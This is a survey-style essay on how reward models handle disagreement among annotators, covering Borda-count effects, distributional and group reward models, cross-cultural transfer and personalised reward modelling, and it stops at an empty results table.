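Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. Their samples were small, and they inferred the causes without asking the annotators again. The study shows that most disagreements have a sensible explanation, but it doesn't show how stable each person's preferences are, since someone who chose the shorter answer might choose the longer one next time.

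### When 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B

Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer response A and the other 40% always prefer response B. The pooled reward model, trained on everyone's comparisons together, predicts the overall split correctly when the gap between the scores is

ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41.

A million more comparisons would leave the gap between the two responses' scores at 0.41. The scores are the same whether 60% of annotators always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, or every annotator picks A 60% of the time at random. In both cases, a policy that maximises the score gives everyone A. If the choices are random, no particular group is worse off, but if there are two lasting groups, 40% of people always get the response they like less.

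The penalty for moving away from the starting model softens this only a little. The best policy under the usual objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/β). If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, the trained policy writes A

1.5^(1/β)

times as often as B. With β = 1, it would match the 60–40 split. With β = 0.1, it writes A 98% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs, which would raise the figure to 99.97%.

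If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, a policy that gives everyone A satisfies 60% of them. A policy that matches the split, giving A at random 60% of the time and B the other 40%, would satisfy only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average, because it would often give people the wrong one. No policy that treats all users alike can satisfy more than 60% here, but one that was given each user's preference could satisfy everyone.

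In practice, reward models don't keep the gap between two responses' scores small when annotators are divided. Zhang and colleagues combined the labels of HelpSteer2's annotators by majority vote and trained a reward model to predict the resulting ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average gap was 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed, 1.22 where they diverged, and 1.34 on the most sharply divided pairs. Bradley–Terry models had the same weakness, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority choice. The size of the gap distinguished divided pairs from agreed ones no better than guessing.

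An AI judge did no better at recognising disagreement, naming a winner for 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of those they agreed on. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A benchmark that uses such a judge may therefore penalise a model for a cautious policy that many people would prefer.

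### How the majority's second choice can win

With three responses, the pooled reward model can rank two of them in the opposite order from the majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank A above B above C, and 40% rank B above C above A. They see all three pairs equally often. The table shows what they choose and what the best-fitting reward model predicts.

| Pair | Actual choices | Reward model's prediction |
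|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% choose A | 42% choose A |
| A or C | 60% choose A | 78% choose A |
| B or C | 100% choose B | 82% choose B |

B wins 70% of its comparisons, A 60% and C 20%. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. A policy that maximises the score therefore writes B, although most people prefer A to B.

This happens because each response has only one score, and no set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages. Training adjusts each score until the response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. With 100 comparisons of each pair, B's predicted wins are 82 against C and 58 against A, which add up to the 140 it actually won. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins against every opponent, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as their total wins.

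If annotators never see C, A scores highest, by the same 0.41 as in the simpler example. A also leads if each pair that includes C appears less than half as often as the pair of A and B. Only the developer's choice of comparisons has changed, not anyone's preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding similar options can also change the winner. For example, if a language model writes many near-copies of C, B gets many easy wins.

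Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they had in mind. They prove that, whatever the hidden context, if a developer compares all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score equal to the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the others.

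There is a case for Borda's choice, B, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. But a developer may expect the reward model to follow the majority or to maximise the benefit to users, and it may do neither.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Suppose including the information makes the answer 10 points better for the 20% who need it and 1 point worse for everyone else. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But the reward model scores the answer without the information higher, because 80% of users choose that answer and their choices don't show how much the difference matters to them.

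The reward model's ranking matches average benefit if hidden differences between people make their valuations vary in the same way for every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Borda counts also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three responses, suppose the 60% who prefer A falsely claim to like C more than B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but C now wins 50% and B only 40%, so A scores highest. Most annotators couldn't plan this because they don't know what else the developer will compare, but they may still try to influence the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which people changed their judgments because they believed they were training a system.

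The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, real reward models are trained on few comparisons and have to generalise across prompts, so they follow the Borda count only roughly. Generalising can also cause errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model that scores responses by adding up weighted features can score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

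### Predicting a spread of scores

Instead of a single score, a reward model can predict a range that reflects how differently people value a response. In the version with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, the predicted probability that someone prefers A is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60–40 split can then come from a small difference in means or from a large one with a wide spread.

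Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained a reward model on these choices without labels showing which criterion each annotator had used. They then gave the model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful response higher.

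| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, cautious choice, both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range of scores for each response helped only after the researchers also changed how they used the range. The cautious version ranks each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores, so a response that is very good by one standard and terrible by another ranks low.

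Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their scores penalises those that strongly divide people. If the scores are normally distributed, the 1st percentile is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. A response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 therefore gets −1.33 and loses to one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which gets 0.03. This makes sense for dangerous requests, but in creative writing it would favour answers that nobody minds over answers that some people love.

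The range can also be hard to learn. Zhang and colleagues tried an earlier mean-and-variance method on MultiPref, and it predicted people's choices only 53.3% of the time, compared with 66.3% for an ordinary model. Their own version, which also learned from ties and from whether preferences were slight or strong, matched the ordinary model's accuracy. It was somewhat better than chance at finding pairs that divided annotators. Given one such pair and one that annotators agreed on, both chosen at random, it would rate the divided pair as more divisive 61.5% of the time.

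Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain part of the difficulty. Comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted choice unchanged. To fix the scale, they add two labels for each response, showing whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. For example, if the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of people think a response clears the low bar while 50% think it clears the high one, its mean and standard deviation must both be about 1. In the experiments, AI judges and other reward models supplied the extra labels, so it remains unclear how much human work the method would need.

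### Separate groups, the worst-off group and other voting rules

A range of scores shows that people disagree, but not which people prefer which responses. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) instead train several reward models, one for each group of people with similar preferences. The groups don't have to be known in advance, because an algorithm alternates between estimating which reward model best explains each person's choices and retraining the models using those estimates.

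To group annotators by preference, a developer needs several judgments from each person and a record of who made them. With one anonymous comparison per person, two groups with fixed tastes look the same as a single group that chooses at random. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that when the groups are unknown, annotators need to compare three responses at a time rather than two.

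The developer then has to decide how much each group counts. Chakraborty and colleagues train the policy to maximise the lowest score among the groups. In their demonstration, most of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. Training on a single reward model produced text that was positive but not short. Since a review can be both, a policy can satisfy the minority with little loss to the majority.

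Protecting the worst-off group lowers overall satisfaction much more when people want incompatible things. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and everyone gains equally from getting their favourite. Protecting the worst-off group then means giving A half the time and B half the time, which satisfies 50% of people, whereas always giving A would satisfy 60%. The split would still be half and half if only 1% preferred B, and satisfaction would drop from 99% to 50%. The method also compares scores between groups, although a group can have larger score gaps just because its members answer more consistently. *MPO* (2025) also lists practical drawbacks, including unstable training and the computing needed for several reward models.

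Developers can also choose a voting rule explicitly. *Differential Voting* (2026) designs training losses that follow various classical voting rules instead of the Borda count. A rule that picks the response that a majority prefers to each of the others would choose A in the example with three responses, whether or not annotators saw C, but it would give 40% of people their last choice.

Sometimes no response is preferred by a majority to every other. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general preferences, the probability of such a cycle approaches 1 as the number of annotators grows. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) therefore proposes making the policy's choices reflect each group's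 share of the population. In the two-response example, this gives the 60–40 mixture, which is fairer to the minority but satisfies only 52% of people.

### More annotators, the same number of comparisons

A larger pool of annotators represents more people, but it can make a single reward model worse. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated robots in *PrefMoE*. They drew the same total number of comparisons from pools of 10, 25, 50 and 100 annotators, trained policies on the resulting reward models, and measured how well the robots moved.

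PrefMMT, a standard reward model, did worse as the number of annotators grew, while PrefMoE, which combines four scoring components called experts, stayed almost level. The two scored nearly the same with 10 annotators, but with 100, PrefMMT averaged 77.4 and PrefMoE 84.3. PrefMoE with one expert is identical to PrefMMT, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding experts. The extra experts did not help on two tasks where annotators probably used the same criterion. PrefMoE succeeded 74.7% of the time at opening a door, compared with 80.8% for PrefMMT, and 73.8% of the time at closing a window, compared with 74.4%.

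Yuan and colleagues think that different experts in PrefMoE learn different people's criteria, such as a steady gait or fast progress. But PrefMoE weights its experts according to the robot's behaviour and doesn't take into account who the annotator is, so it gives each clip one score even when two people disagree about the same pair. It is more flexible than other pooled reward models, but it is still pooled and can't serve two users with opposite tastes.

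The experts seem to give PrefMoE an advantage with labeling mistakes as well as with real disagreement. When the researchers reversed more of the labels at random, PrefMoE lost about 3.4 points for each additional 10% reversed, while PrefMMT lost about 6.8. The robots' scores came from the benchmarks' own reward functions, so they measured how well the robots did the task, not how many annotators liked the result. With a pool of only 10 people, a standard model may score higher on the task while giving the developer less information about what everyone else wants.

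## Does a model trained on some annotators suit people who gave no feedback?

The best-known test of this question came with InstructGPT in 2022. Annotators who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues also split the training annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested the models on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of new annotators 69.6% of the time.

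Both figures are close to the rate at which the training annotators agreed with one another, which was 72.6%. A reward model therefore predicted a new annotator's choice only about three points less accurately than a colleague's choice would have. At that agreement rate, the best possible score for a pooled reward model is between 73% and 84%, depending on whether annotators disagree about every pair or only some, so there was room to improve by 3 to 14 points. The held-out annotators agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time, perhaps because the outputs they compared were easier to tell apart.

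The average drop of 2.8 points could come from a slight loss of accuracy on every question or a large loss on a few. If new annotators have the opposite preference on some pair, a model that would have been right 72.4% of the time is right only 27.6% of the time, a loss of 44.8 points. Reversed preferences on about 6% of comparisons, with no change on the others, would therefore be enough to produce the whole drop.

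The new annotators were also not very different from the old ones, since they came from the same vendors, although they didn't have to pass the screening test. More than 96% of the data was in English. The customers who wrote the prompts did not judge the answers, so annotators had to guess what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues say they fitted the model to a specific group of people, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia who were following OpenAI's instructions. The customers were an unusual group too, since OpenAI had chosen them from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

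### What happens when different people choose the model

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a much wider range of people: 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. The participants talked to 21 language models about topics they chose themselves. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers used the ratings to find out which of these models different groups would choose, but did not train a model on them.

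The rankings varied with who the participants were and what they talked about. One model, Mistral-7B, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this variation was chance, because even random samples of 100 people often differed on which of the top ten models was best. Different groups also asked about different things, but even within clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", people differed in the answers they preferred.

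The researchers tested how much the choice of annotators matters by simulating a developer choosing between models. They drew panels of people, selected the model each panel rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited a wider population. Small panels were more likely to pick a model that the wider population liked less. In the US sample, panels of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by 100 representative people. Panels of 100 white participants chose models that suited the population as a whole at least as well, but suited non-white participants less well, a difference that the overall average doesn't show.

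No model came close to pleasing everyone. The most popular model in the US sample was a participant's first choice at most 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others. Picking at random from four would give 25%, so people's tastes partly overlapped. All the participants spoke English, and most were white, Western and educated, so tastes may differ more across the world's users.

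### Answers too similar to reveal a difference

Recruiting varied annotators helps only if the answers they compare differ in ways that matter to them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want an answer that mentions their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, annotators can't express a preference between the two, so the reward model can't learn it.

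To measure the problem, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers. Three of these were written or edited to differ in values, along one of several dimensions. The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey:

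- traditional and religious values against secular and rational ones
- an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") against an emphasis on individual freedom ("self-expression").

People's choices varied widely within every country, but the answers of 21 language models did not. In English, almost all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. When a model independently wrote four answers to the same prompt, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time.

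The researchers then tested whether training could overcome this. They took prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge choose between answers as someone with a particular set of values might, for example by always picking the more traditional one. They trained two Llama models on these choices with several methods, including DPO. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the trained models beat the untrained ones only slightly more often than chance. The researchers repeated the experiment with answers from a single model, which they asked to write four "that represent diverse values". The trained models then won around 70% to 90% of the time.

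The judge's preferences were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the answers. A large panel of traditionalists comparing the original answers would probably have taught the model little about what they wanted. Tests of new annotators can miss preferences for the same reason. If all the answers share the same values, two groups can agree on which is clearer or more accurate without revealing that both would have preferred something else.

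Meta has released Community Alignment, a dataset collected with the more varied answers. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's choices on the same prompt.

### Reward models for seven countries

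If people in different countries want different things, a reward model trained on one country's judgments should predict that country's preferences better than a general one. Deepak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, using PRISM participants from seven countries. They further trained a general reward model on comparisons from each country. They kept 15% of each country's participants for testing, so every test judgment came from someone the model had not learned from.

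| Country | General model | Trained further on the country's comparisons | With filtering and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 66.1% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |

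The last column uses the researchers' own method. It first discards the comparisons that the general model already predicts correctly, which make up between half and two-thirds of the data. It gives each of the others a weight of

e^((r(chosen) − r(rejected))/β),

where r is the general model's score and β sets how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a comparison on which the general model mildly disagrees with the annotator, by 0.5 points, gets a weight of 0.61. One on which it disagrees by 3 points gets 0.05. The researchers reason that a strong disagreement is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view. But if most people in a country firmly reject what the general model likes, the method will learn least from the comparisons that show this most clearly.

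The average gain of 3.6 points from ordinary training is the net result of corrections and new errors. The country models were right on only 27% of the judgments that the general model had got wrong. Together with the overall scores, this suggests that the extra training corrected about 11 of every 100 judgments and made about 8 others wrong. When the researchers trained only on the disagreements, without the weighting, average accuracy fell to 46.9%, which is worse than guessing. The models had apparently unlearned preferences that people in all these countries share.

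Some of the improvement may be unrelated to nationality. PRISM's answers are short, and many of its conversations cover controversial subjects, so further training on data from any PRISM participants might have helped. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same amount of data from other countries, so it can't separate this effect from that of nationality.

In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of the five countries in Community Alignment. The models did about 5% better than the best alternative on personalised reward modelling, which included tests on a different dataset, PRISM. Those tests are a harder test of transfer because both the people and the prompts were new. However, the models also used each person's age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics, and wrote out an explanation based on psychological theories before choosing,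 so the gain can't be credited to the country data alone.

### Do reward models recognise local customs?

In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether general reward models can tell what is appropriate in a particular culture. Their benchmark, CARB, covers ten cultures and their languages. The reward model has to pick the one suitable answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model averaged 76.5%. Scores were generally higher and steadier for languages with plenty of training data. Models scored highest on safety and lowest on values.

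These scores probably overstate how well the models understand a culture. AI models wrote all the answers, using material about a mismatched culture for the wrong ones. A reward model could therefore score well by checking whether an answer mentioned the right country, and the researchers found that most of the models relied heavily on such surface clues.

The scenarios in *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) never state the relevant custom, and general reward models did much worse. The researchers had language models write up to 16 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose one.

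| How the answer was chosen (out of 16) | NormCompass (1–5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| By seven general reward models | 3.60–3.83 | 54.5–56.2 |
| By a reward model trained on cultural norms | 3.92 | 60.2 |

On CultureForest, all seven general reward models did worse than random selection, and worse still when choosing from 16 answers than from 8, as we would expect if they tended to score less appropriate answers slightly higher. Using such a model for reinforcement learning can do more damage. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model against a general reward model, the Qwen model's CultureForest score fell from 56.2 to 24.0, though its NormCompass score rose from 3.27 to 3.52. Because one score fell so sharply while the other rose, something besides cultural sense, such as a change in how the model wrote its answers, may explain part of the fall.

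The results of both projects are more about published norms than people's preferences. An answer that follows a country's etiquette perfectly can still annoy someone who lives there, and nobody asked a sample of local users which answer they preferred.

### Carrying over a sense of humour

Jokes are an extreme case, because judging them depends heavily on the audience's taste and hardly on accuracy. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, trained preference models on three collections: Reddit jokes with users' votes, a mixture of human and AI jokes judged by workers hired through Scale AI, and AI-written one-liners judged on the website Humor Arena. A language model compared each pair of jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay and dark humour. A simple statistical model then learned how much each audience cared about each feature.

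| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit was the most accurate on its own collection, but on the other two it scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model trained on the Scale AI judgments did better on both other collections than on its own. Accuracy on new people therefore depends partly on how predictable those people are, and a low score doesn't always mean that their tastes are far from the annotators'. The collections also differed in their jokes as well as their judges, and Reddit votes partly reflect when a joke appeared and how many people saw it.

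Some preferences carried over. A clear punchline and a subverted expectation mattered in all three collections, while other features mattered to only one audience. Tikhonov and Ivanov also used the Humor Arena model to select jokes for a competition with human judges. Their entry came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish, although this was partly due to the models that wrote the jokes.

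The public reward model in Meta's Llama 2 tests similarly lost accuracy on ordinary chatbot answers, and again both the responses and the annotators had changed.

### Which differences between people matter?

In the largest of these studies, people's preferences among models seem to vary more with age than with politics or ethnicity. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK talked with pairs of models, drawn from a set of 28, and chose the better one. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

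Ranks can exaggerate such differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a few votes could move one several places. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits participants for studies like this one and so has an interest in showing that developers need representative samples. Still, the comparison between age and the other characteristics used the same models and method.

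These differences can carry over into trained models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. They then trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups and used an AI model to score the results. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored higher on the same measure than those trained on Black participants'.

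These differences were consistent across seven base models, but they were only 3 to 5 percentage points. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by about 24 points compared with no training, which is about seven times the difference in toxicity between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

People within each group disagreed a lot too. Ali and colleagues found that agreement on toxicity within the groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also found a wide spread of values within each country. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026), a five-country study of conflicts between custom and personal preference, found that people agreed least when judging situations in their own culture.

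A real difference between groups may not help much in predicting what one person wants. Suppose 65% of younger users and 55% of older users prefer response A. The best guess for both groups is A, so knowing someone's age doesn't improve the prediction. If the figures were 55% and 45%, and the groups were equally large, knowing the person's age would raise accuracy from 50% to 55%. Demographic groups are more useful for checking whom a model serves badly than for deciding how to respond to a particular user.

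Some of what a model learns from feedback carries over to languages in which it received almost none. InstructGPT, for example, could follow instructions in French, although it often replied in English. But a model can also express different values in different languages. In the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, some models moved towards traditional and survival values when they answered in Hindi. Comparisons made in English won't show whether users like the Hindi answers.

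OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's annotators to skip questions that required knowledge they lacked. This avoids uninformed judgments, but it leaves the training data with few comparisons on the questions specialists ask. A test with new annotators who skip the same questions would not show whether the model suits specialists.

### Shared quality or too narrow a test?

Reward models may mostly learn a sense of quality that people share. This would explain why InstructGPT's reward models lost so little accuracy on new annotators, and why a general model already agreed with at least half of the judgments from each of seven countries. People also say they want many of the same things. PRISM participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, with a much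 wider spread.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can choose answers that meet an individual user's needs. Models given no information about the user chose the right answer 70–75% of the time, while a model given the user's own criteria did so 98–99% of the time. As a rough estimate, general standards such as clear structure and useful advice were enough for 40–50% of the possible improvement over the 50% expected from guessing, and the rest depended on information about the user.

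The same division between skill and preference appears in robotics. The basket-tossing robot in the study by Biyik and colleagues learned both how to throw and which basket each person preferred. A second user who preferred a different basket could keep everything the robot had learned about throwing, but would have to correct which basket it aimed for.

The other explanation is that the tests used people and answers too similar to reveal a failure. In InstructGPT's case, the people were clearly too similar, and the answers probably were too. The Community Alignment experiments are the strongest evidence for this explanation, because they kept the prompts and the judge's preferences the same and changed only the range of answers. The survey behind them has the opposite bias, because the researchers chose answers to bring out differences in values, which everyday requests may seldom do.

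Both readings can be right, because they apply to different requests. A model trained on other people's judgments will probably work well for someone who wants a bug fixed or a letter shortened, but it may not for someone who asks how to raise a child or mourn a parent. The problem will barely show up in a benchmark made up mostly of the first kind of request. If users' preferences are the reverse of the annotators' on one request in ten, and the model would otherwise be right 75% of the time, its average accuracy falls only to 70%. But it is wrong on three-quarters of those requests, and the same users may face the problem repeatedly.

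A more convincing test would recruit people from outside the annotators' population, let them ask their own questions, and offer them answers that differ in values as well as quality. PRISM-X, the follow-up to PRISM (described in a later section), does not meet this standard because its participants had already given ratings.

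## Can a model adapt to a new user from a few of that user's judgments?

A personalised reward model can score the same response differently for different people. Training a separate model for each person would take far more comparisons than most people will make. Most methods therefore use many people's comparisons to learn how tastes differ, then use a new user's few choices to estimate that user's tastes. In the best recent results with real people's choices, these methods correctly predicted one or two more choices in every hundred than a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons. Another recent study found no gain.

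### Shared features, personal weights

Most of these methods use some version of the formula

r_u = w_u1·f1 + w_u2·f2 + …

Here r_u is the predicted score of a response for user u. The basis reward functions f1, f2 and so on each score the response in a different way, and the weights w_u1, w_u2 and so on are how much each score matters to the user. The developer learns the basis functions and the training users' weights together by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss on all of those users' comparisons. For a new user, the developer keeps the basis functions fixed and estimates only the weights.

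Suppose f1 measures brevity and f2 measures warmth. Response A has features (1, 0) and response B has (0, 1), so the gap between their scores is w1 − w2. If a new user picks A in 4 of 5 such choices, the best-fitting gap is the one that predicts A 80% of the time:

w1 − w2 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The model can now predict the user's choices on other pairs. If the features of two responses differ by (0.5, −0.5), the score gap is half of 1.39, and the model predicts that the user will choose the first response 67% of the time. But if they differ by (1, 1), the gap is w1 + w2, and the user's five choices provide no information about that sum. The developer would have to ask about a different kind of pair to estimate it, which is one reason to choose the questions carefully.

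Five choices are also weak evidence about w1 − w2. Someone with no preference has a 19% chance of picking A at least four times out of five. If the user had picked A all five times, the best-fitting gap would be infinite. A sensible method therefore moves its estimate towards the population average. Suppose the gap has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across the population. After 4 picks of A out of 5, the most probable gap is only 0.29, which predicts A 57% of the time. After 40 out of 50, it is 0.96, which predicts A 72% of the time. Unless people differ a great deal, a few choices should change the predictions only slightly.

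Limits on the weights also affect which users a model can represent. LoRe (Low-Rank Reward Modeling), a 2025 method by Bose and colleagues, requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. In the example, w1 + w2 would then be 1 for every user, and the model would predict 73% on the (1, 1) pair whatever the user had chosen. With only one basis function, LoRe can't represent two people with opposite tastes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated users who often disagreed. With one basis function, LoRe predicted 51% of their choices, while a version that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. LoRe caught up when it had two functions, because one can be the reverse of the other.

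### Finding the weights

LoRe fits a new user's weights by gradient descent, adjusting them step by step to match that user's choices. So does PReF, the method introduced in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Both methods risk overfitting. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tested PReF on simulated users whose tastes were random mixtures of ten reward models. PReF correctly predicted 94.4% of choices for training users, who had given 45 labels each, but only 81.1% for new users, who had given nine each. A pooled reward model predicted 90.5% for the same new users.

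An encoder avoids this fitting. It is a network, trained on many people, that reads a user's past choices and produces an estimate directly. In VPL (Variational Preference Learning), the encoder condenses the choices into a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. VRF (Variational Reward Factorization), the method of Lee, Kweon and colleagues, turns each past comparison into an estimate m of the user's position in a space of preferences, with a variance v that reflects how uncertain the estimate is. It combines the estimates as

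position = (m1/v1 + m2/v2 + …) / (1/v1 + 1/v2 + …).

If one comparison gives an estimated position of 1 with a variance of 1, and another gives −1 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 0.6. Each basis function has a position in the same space, and the functions nearest to the user get the largest weights. Once the language model has processed the comparisons, adapting to a user takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 for methods that use gradient descent. For a million users, that adds up to about 10 minutes, compared with 23 to 32 hours.

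A third approach keeps gradient descent but learns better starting weights. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls its version Meta Reward Modeling. For each training user, the algorithm takes one gradient step on 10% of that person's comparisons and tests the adjusted weights on the other 90%. It then changes the starting weights and the basis functions so that the same step would have produced better predictions. After many repetitions, a few of a user's choices are enough to adjust the starting weights so that they predict well. Training each user's weights independently instead lowered accuracy on new users in PRISM from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the pooled model's 64.2%. Using more than two basis functions brought no clear improvement.

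Other methods describe the user in words. In *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads three of a user's past choices, writes a profile suited to the current request, and turns it into a weighted list of criteria for scoring responses. The method also sorts users with similar profiles into 50 groups, called prototypes, and can add scores based on the preferences of similar users.

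On data from Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM's accuracy rose from 59.8% with one of a user's past choices to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and was 72.5% with four. A pooled reward model of the same size scored 67.2%, so a developer with only one or two choices per user would have done better to use the pooled model. The test covered 131 users and the standard errors were around 2 points, so the exact number of choices needed to beat the pooled model is uncertain.

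Using scores based on similar users helped much less. Scores based only on eight similar users were 66.9% accurate, while averaging 16 scores based on the user's own choices gave 73.9%. Adding eight similar users to those 16 scores raised accuracy to 75.9%, but averaging 32 scores based on the user's own choices did almost as well, at 75.6%.

### When the labels have no effect

The simplest way to personalise a reward model is to put the user's past comparisons in the prompt, with each response labelled "chosen" or "rejected". Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether models trained this way use the labels. They swapped the labels so that the prompt described someone with the opposite tastes, and 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same.

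The models did use the history. On one dataset, including it raised accuracy on the training examples from about 50% to at least 97%, but accuracy on new examples from the same dataset was only 52% to 53%. The researchers suspect that the models had learned shortcuts, such as associating certain past questions with certain answers.

The alternative stores each past comparison as a small change to some of the model's parameters. The change depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so reversing the labels reverses its direction. This raised accuracy on new examples to about 75%. However, all the users were simulated, and the pooled model scored 50% on this dataset, so personalisation had much more room to improve accuracy than it does with real people. The swapping test would be a useful check for any personalised model, because it needs no new human judgments.

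### Results with real people's choices

Two of these methods have been tested on new users in both PRISM and TL;DR, the Reddit summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. The table compares them with pooled models trained on the same data.

| Method and dataset | Labels from each new user | Pooled model, new users | Personalised model, new users | Personalised model, training users |
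|---|---|---|---|---|
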